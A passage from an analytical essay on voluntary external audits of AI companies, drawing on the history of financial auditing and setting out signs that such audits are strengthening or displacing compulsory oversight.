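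This is the best defence of the broad support for audits. It means that disagreement about their purpose is no reason to delay them, provided people agree on what the auditor should do. Such an agreement may last longer than one based on a single theory. If the insurer later decides that the logs don't help to set prices, the other two still have their own reasons to support the agreement.

But Sunstein also described "incompletely specified" agreements, in which people share a general principle but disagree about particular cases. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people still disagree about abortion. The 98% support for audits seems closer to this kind of agreement, because the survey left out most of the particulars. A better match for the endangered species example would be a specific rule that people support for different reasons, such as one giving auditors the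 right to disclose that a company has redacted their evidence.

A vague agreement can still get work started, and that work may make more specific agreement possible. METR's history partly supports this argument. In its early work with AI companies, METR signed non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. By October 2026, after its spring pilot with four companies, six of its staff had employee-like access at Anthropic. METR had needed time to hire and train those people, and Anthropic had by then seen how METR handled secrets and disagreements. But other causes may have mattered more. The October arrangement came after the attack on Hugging Face, when companies were under pressure to show that they were in control.

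Financial audits were also voluntary at first. The economist George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors in 1926, before the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required public companies to be audited. A trained profession already existed when Congress debated who should do the audits. A senator asked one of its leaders, Arthur Carter, who audited the auditors, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress decided that private firms would do the audits.

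That history gives more reason for optimism about developing auditing skills than about how quickly audits will become stronger. Congress acted only after the crash of 1929, when abuses that voluntary audits had not prevented came to light. It created a dedicated supervisor for auditors nearly seventy years later, after Enron collapsed. Weak audits did lead to stronger ones, but two financial disasters contributed to the change. People who expect AI to become very dangerous within a few years can't rely on such a slow process.

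### Signs of growth and signs of replacement

The terms on which companies renew their first audit agreements are a better measure of progress than the number of audits, which would rise whether weak audits were becoming stronger or crowding out stronger ones. Transluce's fuller assessment of OpenAI is due in early 2027. The six-week pilot will have been a useful start if Transluce gets broader access and can publish its findings on a model once that model is released. If OpenAI instead offers another short look at a handful of models, Mowshowitz's fear that the company is retreating from Altman's promise will look justified.

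Auditors' influence on decisions also matters. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations could fail even with good access if evaluators had too few resources or their findings had little influence. A company could show that it acts on findings by delaying a release, changing its monitoring or abandoning a training method in response to one, and by letting the auditor report the change. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. To help outsiders judge whether audits work, the published report would then need to include both the original problem and the repair, because a report on only the repaired system would not show what the auditor had contributed.

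It would also be a good sign if a company renewed an agreement with an auditor that had embarrassed it. METR's November reports were too mild to test this well. If a company dropped its auditor after a harsher report and hired a friendlier one, other auditors would learn that harsh reports can lose them clients.

People who learn auditing in these weak private pilots could help build strong public audits by going on to staff the EU's AI Office, the American government's testing centre or the firms that audit under the Illinois law. If most of them take jobs at the companies they assessed, those companies will gain the expertise instead. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include cooling-off periods, which could slow that movement but won't create public jobs for auditors. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent, public analysis of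 how many audits take place and how good they are. Without it, even people who follow the field closely will struggle to tell whether quality is rising.

Lawmakers' behaviour would provide the clearest evidence that the voluntary accord was replacing compulsory audits. Signatories might cite the accord when testifying against a compulsory audit, or Congress might override the Illinois requirement before federal auditors were ready. Evidence that the accord was growing into law would be companies supporting legislation that turned their voluntary terms into rights, including an auditor's right to stay on after a critical report.

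Both could happen at once. A company might give its auditors steadily better access because doing so kept Congress from acting. The audits would get stronger each year, but the company could still end them.
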